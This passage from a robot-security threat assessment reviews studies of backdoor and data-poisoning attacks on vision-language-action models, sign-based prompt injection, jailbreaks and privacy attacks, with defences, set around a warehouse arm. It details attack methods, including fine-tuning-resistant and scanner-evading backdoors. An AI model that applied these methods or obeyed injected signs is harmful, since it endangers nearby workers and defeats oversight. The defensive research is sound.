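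| Backdoor poisoning | A wrong action only when a trigger is present | Training data, and later an input to the running robot | Recordings pair a blue mug with a dropped carton, and someone later puts a blue mug on the rack |
| Clean-label poisoning, a variant of the other three | Any of the above | The scenes in the training data, but not the recorded actions | Someone places odd objects near the rack while an honest operator steers |
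| Model poisoning | Any of the above | The parameters or the training process | Someone edits the original weights before the maker downloads them |

The maker will probably notice availability poisoning, because an arm that drops most cartons fails its acceptance test. Targeted poisoning is harder to find, but a test that covers every bay would reveal the example in the table. A backdoor can go undetected even in a thorough test of normal work.

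Concealing the behaviour this way adds a second step to the attack, because the behaviour planted in training stays dormant until someone presents the trigger. A different person can do this, with no more access than a visitor who leaves a mug on a shelf. If the trigger is an everyday object, it may also appear by accident.

### How a backdoor passes the acceptance test

When some of the demonstrations are poisoned, the imitation loss that training minimises splits into two parts:

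$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoned share of the data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ measures how badly the model fits the normal demonstrations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$ measures the same for the poisoned ones, which contain the trigger and show the attacker's chosen action. The model can fit both sets because the trigger distinguishes them. It learns to drop the carton when a mug is present and pick it otherwise.

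An acceptance test without mugs measures only the first part. Suppose a mug appears by chance in one test run in a thousand. In 500 runs, the tester has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one mug, and a single dropped carton would look like an ordinary failure.

Fitting both parts can be difficult when the two kinds of scene look nearly alike but require different movements. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this gradient interference. The researchers compared the gradient of the normal task, $g_c$, with that of the backdoor, $g_p$:

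$$\mathrm{Sim}(\theta)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_p}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

A value of 1 means that both would change the parameters in the same way, and −1 means that they would change them in opposite ways. With an adapted version of an earlier attack, the value stayed around −0.4. When the two conflict like this, the many normal demonstrations outweigh the few poisoned ones, or the model does neither task well. Much of the research on robot backdoors is about getting around this conflict, and most of the methods assume the attacker can do more than slip in some recordings.

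### Backdoors planted by whoever runs the training

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack by someone who trains a model for a customer. The attacker first adjusts the part of the model that processes images, so that scenes with a trigger produce very different internal features from scenes without it. They then freeze that part and train the rest on normal demonstrations. The rest of the model never learns what to do with the unusual features, so when the trigger appears, the arm starts out normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp in a way the attacker did not specify.

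The experiments used simulated tasks and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the tampered OpenVLA model completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks, about as many as the untampered one. The average attack success rate was 96.1% to 98.3%, depending on the trigger. The share of poisoned data matters little here, because an attacker who runs the training can make a triggered copy of any image.

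That success rate isn't simply the share of trials in which the attack worked. It comes from this formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\min\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat S_{\text{trig}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{norm}}}{\hat S_{\text{norm}}}\right)$$

$S_{\text{trig}}$ and $S_{\text{norm}}$ are the tampered model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and the symbols with hats are the same rates for a clean model. The score is high when the trigger makes the tampered model fail most of the tasks that a clean model would have completed, and when the tampered model performs normally without the trigger.

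*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study a threat closer to the warehouse robot's. The attacker poisons a base model before publishing it and cannot influence what customers do with it afterwards. Customers fine-tune the model on clean data, which might be expected to erase the backdoor, so the researchers measured which parts of a VLA model change least during fine-tuning. The image encoder, the language backbone and the layer that connects them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions and read the joint positions. The researchers trained the backdoor only into the parts that barely change.

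After clean fine-tuning, a backdoor attack on OpenVLA had an average success rate of 95.3% in simulation. The average was only 10.8% when the researchers put the backdoor into the parts of the model that change most during fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 96.4% for a clean model.

The same test was repeated on a physical Franka arm with three tabletop tasks, using ordinary objects such as a blue mug as triggers. The attack success rate averaged 79.8%, but the formula overstates the effect because the arm often failed even with the clean model. In the task of picking an object into a box, the clean model succeeded in 18% of attempts and the tampered model in 2% with the trigger present. The formula gives an attack success rate of 88.9% for this task, although the trigger changed the outcome of only about 16 attempts in 100. Across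 the three tasks, success with the trigger in view was 29% for the clean model and about 5% for the tampered one. That is a large effect, but it would be easier to judge on an arm that usually succeeds.

The two studies disagree about whether *BadVLA*'s backdoor survives fine-tuning. *BadVLA* reports average success rates above 90% after further training on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested the same attack and measured 31.7% in simulation and 36.6% on the physical arm. This is puzzling because *BadVLA* also hides its backdoor in the image-processing part of the model, which Zhou and colleagues found to change little. The two studies may have used different amounts of later training. Until the question is resolved, an assessor shouldn't rely on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

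The LoRA parameters that the warehouse robot's maker added might happen to disable a supplier's backdoor, but they don't overwrite it.

### Backdoors planted through the data alone

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter training data but knows nothing about the model and has no part in training it. The trigger is a slightly unusual starting position of the arm's joints, which the model receives along with the camera images, rather than an object. Guo and colleagues searched for a shift small enough to look natural but large enough for a model to learn, using a stand-in model to score the candidates.

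They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer, and poisoned 10% of them by reversing every recorded action. When the trigger was absent, one model succeeded at opening the drawer 91.5% of the time after training with these consistent reversals, but only 68.7% of the time when the wrong actions were random. Random actions have no pattern to learn, so they interfere with normal operation without creating a reliable backdoor.

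The tests used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with 3D-printed parts. Across five models and five tasks, the arm failed its task in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered attempts. Success without the trigger fell by less than four percentage points. The failure rates with the trigger include ordinary failures, which occurred in up to about a fifth of attempts even without it. A clean model might also fail more often from an unusual starting position, so testing one from the same position would show how much of the failure comes from the backdoor.

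Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician as the attacker, since technicians routinely reset an arm's joints. The warehouse equivalents are the contractors in the service-port row. A sensible precaution would be to move the arm to a fixed home position before each job and refuse to start from any other, but this would work only if the reported joint positions are true. In a later reproduction of the attack, researchers fed the model the false starting position at every moment, wherever the arm really was. To do that on the warehouse robot, an attacker would need control of its main computer.

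*ATAAT* presents new backdoor attacks and tests defences on them, although its title mentions a framework "against Backdoor Attacks". One of the attacks uses only poisoned data. The poisoned images contain a visible trigger, by default a yellow sticky note, and a faint pattern that people would hardly notice. The attacker computes the pattern on a public image model so that the backdoor's gradient no longer conflicts with the normal one, then adds it directly to the stored files, so no camera has to pick it up. When the robot runs, the visible trigger alone activates the backdoor.

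Chen and colleagues report that, with 5% of its training data poisoned, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's action in 83.5% of triggered trials on one set of simulated tasks and still completed 88.8% of normal tasks. On another set, the attack's success rate fell from 84.7% to 3.2% when they left out the faint pattern. They also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot.

In the same study, a model trained on more crudely poisoned data completed fewer than 18% of normal tasks, and no maker would release it. However, *State Backdoor* kept normal performance high without using a faint pattern, so plain data poisoning can evidently work when the poisoned actions are consistent. The assessor should keep "altered recordings, no access to training" in the register as a realistic threat.

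### A full hijack from 1% of the data

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot carry out a different task from start to finish by poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when a particular object was on the table, and instead pick up that object and put it on a plate.

The attacker first optimises the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position to draw the model's attention to it and away from the object in the instruction. The attacker then fine-tunes the model with two sets of LoRA parameters, updating one on normal demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones. This keeps the normal demonstrations, which make up 99% of the data, from overwriting what the model learns from the poisoned 1%. Finally, the attacker merges both sets into the main weights, and the result looks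 like any other fine-tuned model.

In simulation, robots running four VLA models completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of triggered runs. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, did so in 86.4% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, it completed the normal task in 95.2% of runs, compared with a published 97.6% for a clean model.

The researchers then trained one policy for a physical arm, an AgileX PiPER, on four tasks, with 200 normal and two poisoned demonstrations for each. The trigger was a blue cup. In 80 trials with the cup present, the arm put it on the plate 46 times (57.5%) and failed its assigned task 72 times (90%). Without the cup, it succeeded in 60.0% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a clean model. Some of the 72 failures would have happened without the trigger. The 46 placements are stronger evidence that the attack worked, since an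 arm is unlikely to pick up a cup its instructions didn't mention and put it on a plate by chance.

This attacker runs the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that anyone who contributes 1% of the recordings can take over a robot. Huang and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks with the same 1% and ordinary training, in which all the data update the same parameters. Depending on the model and the attack, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 7.7% to 17.9% of runs, but it failed its own task in 70% to 94%. Even these weaker backdoors nearly always made the arm move towards the trigger object, and most of the failures came later, when it had to carry the object and put it down. That first movement may be the dangerous one for a worker standing between the arm and the object.

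A contributor who designs the trigger well may need less control over training than the full method assumes. In a further test with the optimised trigger and a single set of LoRA parameters, the robot still completed the attacker's task in 68.8% of runs, though its normal success fell to 89.2%. The attack's special training objectives may account for part of the 68.8%, so the trigger would have to be tested with a trainer who doesn't know about the attack.

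| Study | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Attack success | Normal tasks, compared with a clean model | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Pixel block, mug or stick | All training | 96.1–98.3% by the composite formula | 93.3–100%, against 95–98.3% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary object, such as a blue mug | The base model before release | 95.3% simulated, 79.8% physical, by the same formula | 95.0% against 96.4%; physical 28.3% against 29.3% | Yes |
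| Guo and colleagues | Starting position of the arm | 10% of the data | 89.5–98.3% of triggered attempts failed | Less than 4 points lower | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, data-only attack | Sticky note, plus a faint pattern in the training images | 5% of the data | 83.5% performed the attacker's action | 88.8% against 91.5% | Yes, as a demonstration |
| Huang and colleagues | Optimised object; a blue cup in the physical test | 1% of the data, and the fine-tuning | 78.2% simulated, 57.5% physical, completed the attacker's task | Physical 60.0% against 62.5% | Yes |

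The success rates in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The attack in the last row may be more serious than the one in the first, despite its lower success rate (57.5% against 98.3%), because it made the arm do what the attacker wanted instead of merely fail.

### Who could supply 50 demonstrations

One percent of the warehouse robot's 5,000 demonstrations is 50, which an operator could record in 25 minutes if each takes 30 seconds. If ten operators shared the work equally, each would record 500, ten times the number needed to poison 1% of the data. Anyone with write access to the storage could poison the same share without steering the robot. An outside firm could do it through a batch of recordings it sold to the robot's maker.

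For the threat that Huang and colleagues tested, the assessor should look at whoever ran the fine-tuning, who might be the maker's own engineer or a contractor with rented graphics processors. They have little reason to limit the amount of poisoned data unless somebody else will inspect the data set afterwards. For an attacker who can only supply recordings, the better comparisons are the 5% and 10% in the other studies, or 250 and 500 demonstrations. At 30 seconds each, recording 500 would take a little over four hours.

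These calculations assume that an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, but it may depend on the number of poisoned examples instead. In 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. If the same is true of robots, 50 poisoned demonstrations would be as effective among 50,000 as among 5,000, and the maker would gain no protection by collecting more data.

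The finding may not carry over to robots. The language models only had to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whereas a hijacked arm has to approach, grasp, carry and release an object while the scene changes. Unlike a document, a demonstration contains hundreds of images and actions, and fine-tuning usually repeats it many times. In physical experiments with small data sets, two poisoned demonstrations per task were enough for Huang and colleagues, and ten were enough for Guo and colleagues. To test whether 50 would still work among 50,000, someone would have to keep the 50 fixed and add clean demonstrations. Until then, the assessor should record both the number and the share of poisoned demonstrations.

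### A backdoor in a language planner

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a language model that writes a robot's plan. *MuTRAP* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on a real robot, and the researchers warned that the threat could be fatal. During training, the attacker learns a distribution of triggers instead of a single one and plants the backdoor in the model. The attack then runs on the robot. Because there are many possible triggers, blocking one phrase or removing one object wouldn't prevent the attack.

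Other software can at least check a planner's written plan before the robot acts on it. *PROTEA* (2026) describes one such defence, which first removes objects irrelevant to the task from the description of the robot's surroundings. It keeps the state of the remaining objects in a memory outside the model, updated after every step. A separate language model receives the next action, the actions currently possible, the updated surroundings and the history so far, and judges whether the action is malicious.

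The memory is needed because each step of a harmful plan can look harmless on its own. Putting a cloth on a hob and switching on the hob are both ordinary actions, so recognising the danger of the second requires remembering the first. To test defences against such plans, the researchers built a data set called HarmPlan by inserting malicious behaviour into existing plans and validating the results.

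The judge is also a language model, so it can misjudge a plan, and if the company downloaded it from the same publisher as the planner, it could contain the same backdoor. It depends on a correct description of the surroundings, which a sticker or a false lidar reading could corrupt. It also can't detect whether the arm carries out the approved step. A judge wouldn't help the warehouse robot as built, because the robot's VLA model never writes a plan. The company could add one if the maker later changes to a hierarchy with a written subtask.

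### Reviewing the demonstrations

The most direct defence is to look at the data. The poisoned demonstrations in the 1% study kept the original instruction but showed the robot moving the wrong object. A person who watched the video and read the instruction would probably notice the mismatch. Watching all 5,000 demonstrations at 30 seconds each would take one person about 42 hours, or a week's work, which is much less work than recording them.

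A sample can also be useful. If 50 of 5,000 demonstrations are bad and the reviewer recognises every bad one, a random sample of 300 will include at least one with a probability of about

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

or 95%. If the attacker needs only ten demonstrations, the same sample finds one about 46% of the time.

Video review would miss the attack with reversed actions if the attacker changed only the stored action values, because the video would still show a normal movement. A program could check for this by comparing each recorded action with the arm's next recorded position. If the recorded action is "left" and the arm moves right, the recording is false. If the attacker steered the arm through the wrong movement, the recording would pass this check, but the video would show the wrong movement.

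Clean-label poisoning gets past both checks because the video, the instruction and the actions all agree. The faint pattern in *ATAAT* is also hard to see, but the recorded action is wrong, which might reveal the attack. Automatic filters that discard unusual recordings can also remove an honest operator's recovery from a slipped grasp, because that is unusual too. The model then loses the examples that teach it to recover.

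### What provenance records and signatures can prove

A provenance record lists who steered the robot in each demonstration, which robot they used, the date, and who has changed the file since. The maker can use it to spot a batch that nobody admits to recording. If the maker later finds a backdoor, the record also shows which demonstrations to remove and who else's work to check.

Even an accurate record can describe poisoned data. If an operator deliberately records 50 harmful demonstrations under their own name, the record will correctly show who made them. Being easy to identify may deter staff, but it won't stop somebody using a colleague's account. Records also tend to cover only the company's own data, so the maker can document its 5,000 demonstrations but has to trust what the publisher says about the data behind the original weights.

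Guo and colleagues propose using their backdoor for a limited kind of provenance check. The owner of a data set plants a harmless response to a secret starting position. If someone else's model shows that response, it was probably trained on the owner's data. In their tests, the correct position ranked first among the candidates in 97.3% of cases. This could help a company prove that someone copied its data, but it doesn't test whether the data are clean.

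A valid digital signature on a model file shows only that somebody signed the file with a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, which may be less than buyers expect. Checking the signature would stop an attacker who swaps the weights on a download server without having the key. It would not stop the attack by Zhou and colleagues, in which the publisher poisons the model before release, because the publisher would sign the poisoned file and every later check would succeed.

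The maker's own signature has the same limit. It lets the warehouse company confirm that it received the VLA model the maker intended to send, but if 50 of the demonstrations were bad, the maker unknowingly signed a backdoored model. The register should therefore record whether each signature covers the original weights, the data set, the fine-tuned model or the update that contains it, because a signature on one doesn't verify the others.

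### Scanning the finished model

If the training data are unavailable or belong to someone else, the assessor can examine only the model. Chen and colleagues adapted two older scanning methods to VLA models. STRIP overlays other images on the camera picture and measures how much the output varies, on the assumption that a trigger will dominate the output whatever else is in view. Activation clustering sorts inputs into two groups by the model's internal features, which is meant to separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

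Neither STRIP nor clustering worked well enough to use on a robot. STRIP lowered the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 76.2%, and clustering lowered it to 27.1%. One method raised false alarms on 18.4% of normal samples and the other on 62.5%, but the paper's text and table contradict each other about which method had which rate. Even at the lower rate, an arm that stopped for every alarm would stop on nearly a fifth of harmless inputs. Robots make many different movements in normal work, so an unusual one is weak evidence of a backdoor.

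The most effective defence in their tests was Circuit Breakers, which monitors the model's internal activity and cuts it off when it becomes abnormal. It reduced the success rate of a parameter-tampering variant from 94.5% to 45.2%. The researchers suggest that an attacker could evade it by training the backdoor to keep the internal activity looking normal.

Cleaning the camera images barely helps against backdoors. When Zhou and colleagues compressed the images heavily, the attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time, since the trigger, a blue mug, remains recognizable in a poor image. Image processing is irrelevant to a trigger in the joint positions. Guo and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes parts of the network suspected of carrying a backdoor, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

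Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, show that an attacker can design a backdoor with scanning in mind. Their model misbehaves when it receives an unusual starting position and a special word in the instruction. If a second special word is present, the model behaves normally despite the position. They poisoned 20% of the training data, using half of the poisoned demonstrations to teach the misbehaviour and half to teach the model to suppress it.

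On 100 held-out frames from each of two data sets, this attack succeeded in 66% to 67% of cases, and never when the suppressing word was present. The tests measured the model's output for recorded frames, which is weaker evidence than watching a robot arm. A detector of unusual actions caught the original state backdoor in 96% to 98% of cases, but caught this design and a related one that also needs a visual trigger in only 1% to 18%. STRIP also missed both designs.

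Two other detectors did catch them. One repeats the same triggered input and checks whether the misbehaviour recurs. The other compares the distribution of actions on triggered inputs with the distribution on normal inputs. Both results come from inputs that already contained the trigger, so they don't show how an assessor would find an unknown trigger. The warehouse company should test the arm with mugs, cups and sticky notes, but it can't test every combination of object, position and word.

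Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for parts of a model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This may be hard in practice, because their attack uses parts that also change little in clean models.

### Retraining, and what to keep for it

Further training on clean demonstrations weakens some backdoors without removing them. Huang and colleagues trained their hijacked model for another 5,000 steps on normal data. The attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but the success rate in normal operation also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success may be due to the arm performing worse overall.

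Starting again from clean material is more reliable, and LoRA makes this practical for the warehouse robot. If the maker suspects the demonstrations, it can discard everything that fine-tuning added or changed, remove the suspect recordings and repeat the fine-tuning from the original weights. It must have kept those weights in a separate file, because merging the LoRA additions into the model leaves no separate part to remove. It also needs the provenance records to identify which recordings to leave out.

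If the backdoor is in the original weights, repeating the fine-tuning would start from the same compromised weights. The maker would have to choose another publisher's model, fine-tune it on the 5,000 demonstrations and test the whole robot again. The old and new models would probably not share a supplier's backdoor, so running both on the same recorded scenes could help to find the trigger. Scenes where the models choose very different movements would be the ones to examine, though two models without backdoors will also disagree about many movements.

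## Classifying attacks made through commands and queries

Switching to another publisher's model would remove a supplier's backdoor, but the new model would still act on what people tell it. The warehouse robot takes written jobs and spoken commands, and an attacker can misuse these channels without designing a pattern or altering a recording. Someone who only observes the robot's responses may also learn about its model or training data.

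### Who writes the instruction and who suffers

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompting, the attacker is the system's main user and wants behaviour that the developer has forbidden. A jailbreak is a direct prompt that gets round such a restriction. If a night-shift worker used one to make the arm throw cartons, the victims would be a colleague in the aisle and the owner of the goods. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts text where the model will process it, and the victim is often the main user.

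The company has to respond differently to the two attacks. It can suspend the account of a worker who jailbreaks the robot. But if the harmful text came from a notice on a rack, suspending the account of the worker who sent the job would punish a victim and leave the notice in place.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of systems with several robots, defines "direct" and "indirect" injection differently. An injection is direct if the attacker alters the task text before it reaches the model, for example in a compromised task queue, and indirect if the attacker's text arrives through the robot's observations. By this definition, an intruder who rewrites a job on the warehouse's fleet server makes a direct injection, despite not being the robot's user and even though the staff who sent the job are among the victims. The threat register should therefore record both who wrote the text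 and which channel carried it.

### Orders and observations in one stream

Ordinary software has had a similar problem. Many websites once pasted a visitor's words into a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change what the command did. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so that the database treats the words as data even if they contain SQL.

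Language models have no such separation. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and they compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $f_v$ encodes the image $I$, $f_t$ encodes the text prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ produces the output $y$ from both encodings. $f_l$ has no rule that only $p$ may contain commands. If the image shows a sign with a command on it, the encoding from $f_v$ can represent that command much as the encoding from $f_t$ would.

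Developers can train a model to give some sources priority, or they can mark outside text as untrusted. Both measures reduce the chance that the model will obey a stranger's text, but don't eliminate it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They suggest that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and therefore limit what the model's output can do.

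### Signs that a model reads as orders

Burbano and colleagues tested whether a printed sign could change a robot's decision. Their attacker cannot touch the robot or its software, but can query the same model beforehand and knows its task and standing instructions. A search program varies the sign's wording and colours to find one that works across many images of a scene.

They attacked three applications: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a car deciding whether to brake for pedestrians, and a drone looking for a particular police car. They also printed signs to attack a small robotic vehicle, for which the correct decision was to stop because there was an obstacle in front of it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the output the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the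 search had not used these images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Car and pedestrians | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

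The columns without a sign matter because InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without one. In the pedestrian task, the sign raised its rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made that choice without a sign. One of its explanations noted that the small vehicle could collide with something, then directed the vehicle to proceed because of the sign.

The results for the vehicle come from photographs taken by its camera, so they count wrong decisions, not collisions. But Burbano and colleagues ran the drone task as a complete loop in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, and on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

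The tested models chose a roof, a car or a driving command, which ordinary software would carry out. None of them moved an arm directly. The warehouse robot's VLA model uses bay signs to find its target, so it can evidently use some written text. It is unknown whether the model would follow a written instruction after fine-tuning on 5,000 picking tasks.

A sign with words on it can also be hard to tell apart from an adversarial patch. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the driving decision, which suggests that the meaning of the words mattered. Appearance also mattered in the landing task, where well-chosen words succeeded against GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases in plain black and white and in 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded in only 6.3%. The assessor can class such a sign as indirect prompt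 injection (NISTAML.015) and add evasion (NISTAML.022) if the effect depends on the sign's appearance.

The police-car attack fits the injection class less well. The attacker labelled an ordinary car as a police car, which is a false statement rather than an order, and one that a person might also believe.

### Experiments on language-controlled robots

Researchers showed in 2024 that a robot's own user could jailbreak it. RoboPAIR, by Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, used one language model to write and refine prompts against another that controlled a robot. The targets were a self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2 robot dog, and the attacker's knowledge ranged from white-box to black-box. The reported success rates often reached 100%. Manufacturers have since replaced many of the models from that period, so those rates are weak evidence of how easily a user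 could jailbreak a robot bought today.

Later work also covers requests that are not openly dangerous. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) study instructions that are physically safe but change the task, such as sending a delivery robot to the wrong room. They gave two language models an authorised task and a conflicting instruction that appeared to come from a camera, a microphone or a printed note. In half of the trials, another model rewrote the conflicting instruction after seeing how the tested model had responded.

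Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 23 of 120 trials (19%), and the open model Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120 (72%). Claude resisted most kinds of change but swapped the object it was told to move in 17 of 20 trials. Rewriting the instruction did not always help the attacker, since it lowered Qwen's rate from 83% to 60%.

The experiments used neither a physical robot nor a simulator, so they measure only the plans the models wrote. They do show that a company cannot assume a model that refuses obviously dangerous requests will also refuse dangerous ones that look harmless. An arm that fetches from the wrong bay may be as dangerous to the worker in bay 13 as one that follows an openly violent order.

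### Defences inside and outside the model

Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, combined both kinds of defence on a simulated mobile robot. GPT-4o had to find a red can in a room, while an attacker added misleading text to the human instruction. Inside the prompt, the researchers warned the model that instructions might come from an attacker, and they gave it a record of its previous commands and their results. Outside the model, a short rule checked each forward or backward movement:

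$$l(\theta) - |d| \ge \mathrm{dist} \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r]$$

The lidar's distance reading in direction $\theta$ is $l(\theta)$, the planned movement has length $d$, and $r$ sets how far to either side the rule applies. The robot may move only if at least the safety distance, dist, would remain in every direction checked. No wording can create an exception to this rule, but a false lidar reading could cause it to allow an unsafe movement.

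Zhang and colleagues scored each trial from 0 to 1. Reaching the can scored 1, while running out of time or crashing earned partial credit for exploration.

| Obstacles | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | Defence, no attack | Defence, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Fixed | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Moving | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Fixed and moving | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

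Zhang and colleagues highlight a 267% improvement under attack with both kinds of obstacle. This is the rise from 0.12 to 0.44, which still leaves the robot far from reliable. With moving obstacles, the defence helped a lot in normal operation but barely helped under attack. The defended model flagged an attack in 32% to 53% of its steps, depending on the room. These rates are hard to interpret because they cover all steps, some of which may not have contained an attack. The paper does not state how many trials were run.

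Chepuri and Srivastava keep the decision about what the robot is authorized to do entirely outside the model. An operator confirms a structured task that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and a time limit. The system then signs the task cryptographically. A separate program compares every action the model proposes with the signed task, and another checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

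This program blocked all 109 unauthorised actions that the two models proposed. Comparing a proposed destination with a signed one is simple, so the perfect score is not very surprising. It is harder to write down everything the operator meant. In an early test, the researchers had forgotten to specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the program allowed an unauthorised return. In a separate test, the program accepted all seven legitimate actions, but a sample that small is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 35%.

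The warehouse robot's VLA model proposes movements rather than named actions, so a program would first have to work out which bay and object a movement is heading for. The check on the arm's target bay, suggested earlier as a defence against stickers, does part of this.

### An authorised worker relays a hostile instruction

Suppose a supplier puts a false handling label on a carton, marking its contents for immediate delivery to bay 13. A warehouse worker believes the label and tells the robot to use bay 13, where a colleague is restocking. The worker is authorised and means no harm. The speech recogniser transcribes the command correctly and the VLA model carries it out, so nothing in the robot malfunctions.

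Speaker authentication would not help, because it confirms who spoke, not who devised the instruction. Signing the task would not help either if the worker confirmed it. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their program would enforce a wrong destination if an operator had approved it. The check on the target bay would also pass if the spoken command had changed the job to bay 13.

Authentication still helps against a delivery driver who shouts a command, although an attacker may imitate a voice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, lists impersonation among the threats to speech recognition. The word "stop" needs to work without authentication, because a stranger who sees someone in danger must be able to halt the arm. This also lets strangers halt it for no reason, but the company will probably prefer an occasional false stop to a stop command that works only for recognised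 voices.

Restricting what speech can change protects better against the false label. Chepuri and Srivastava give each field of a task a list of the sources allowed to set it. In the warehouse, only the fleet server might be allowed to set the bay, while speech could stop the robot, make it wait or make it repeat the last pick. The worker would then have to enter bay 13 on the server, which could compare the request with the stock records. If the records list a different bay for the carton, the server could hold the job until a supervisor reviews it.

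This attack is closest to indirect prompt injection, because a third party wrote the text and the victims are the robot's users. But the label deceives a person before any of its content reaches the model, so improving the model would not remove the threat. The register should list the supplier as the attacker and the worker as the route.

### What someone can learn by querying the robot

Some attackers want information from the robot. In model extraction, they submit inputs and record the outputs to learn about the model's design or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker cannot obtain an exact copy this way, but may build a model that performs about as well. Such a model would help a competitor, and it would give someone designing an adversarial patch a better stand-in for the target.

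Much of the warehouse robot's model is public, so only the maker's fine-tuning is left to copy. The maker fine-tuned it on 5,000 demonstrations, and at 30 seconds per pick, the robot produces that many new examples in about 42 hours of work. An attacker who could read its camera images and joint positions on the network might use them to fine-tune the public model in the same way. Encrypting the recordings and restricting access to them would prevent this, but limiting queries would not, because the attacker never sends the robot a query.

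A simple form of membership inference, the test of whether a record was in the training data, relies on the fact that training makes the model's loss small on the examples it learned from. Applied to the imitation loss, the attacker would guess that a recording was in the training set if

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l) < c$$

where $c$ is a threshold, such as the average loss on known training examples. The attacker must already have the recording, and needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its actions. What they gain is confirmation that the maker used it. For a household robot, this could reveal that a certain family took part in a trial. For an industrial one, it could show that the maker had trained on recordings from a customer's site without permission.

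In training-data reconstruction, an attacker tries to recover the records themselves. Researchers have reconstructed training samples from the parameters of small classifiers and have prompted language models to repeat private text word for word. If a similar attack worked on a robot's model, it could expose the layout of a home or what a company stores on its shelves. In a related attack, property inference, the attacker estimates a fact about the whole data set, such as the share of demonstrations recorded in a cold store. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks for other kinds of model, so it is uncertain whether the attacks would work on a VLA model that outputs only movements.

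These attacks currently pose little risk to the warehouse, because the operators recorded the demonstrations at the maker's premises. That would change if the maker used camera images from the warehouse to train its next model and then sent that model to other customers. The company can ask the maker about this before agreeing to upload logs.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. It protects against membership inference and reconstruction but not model extraction, and the noise can reduce accuracy. The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If an operator recorded 500 demonstrations and each counts as a separate record, the guarantee protects the operator much less than it protects any one demonstration.

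Query limits slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. The robot's speed already imposes a limit, since at 30 seconds per pick it can complete at most 2,880 jobs a day. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around such limits. These attackers could presumably spread their queries over several accounts or robots. Query limits also don't affect an attacker who tests instructions on the public weights on their own computer.

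### Late answers in a control loop

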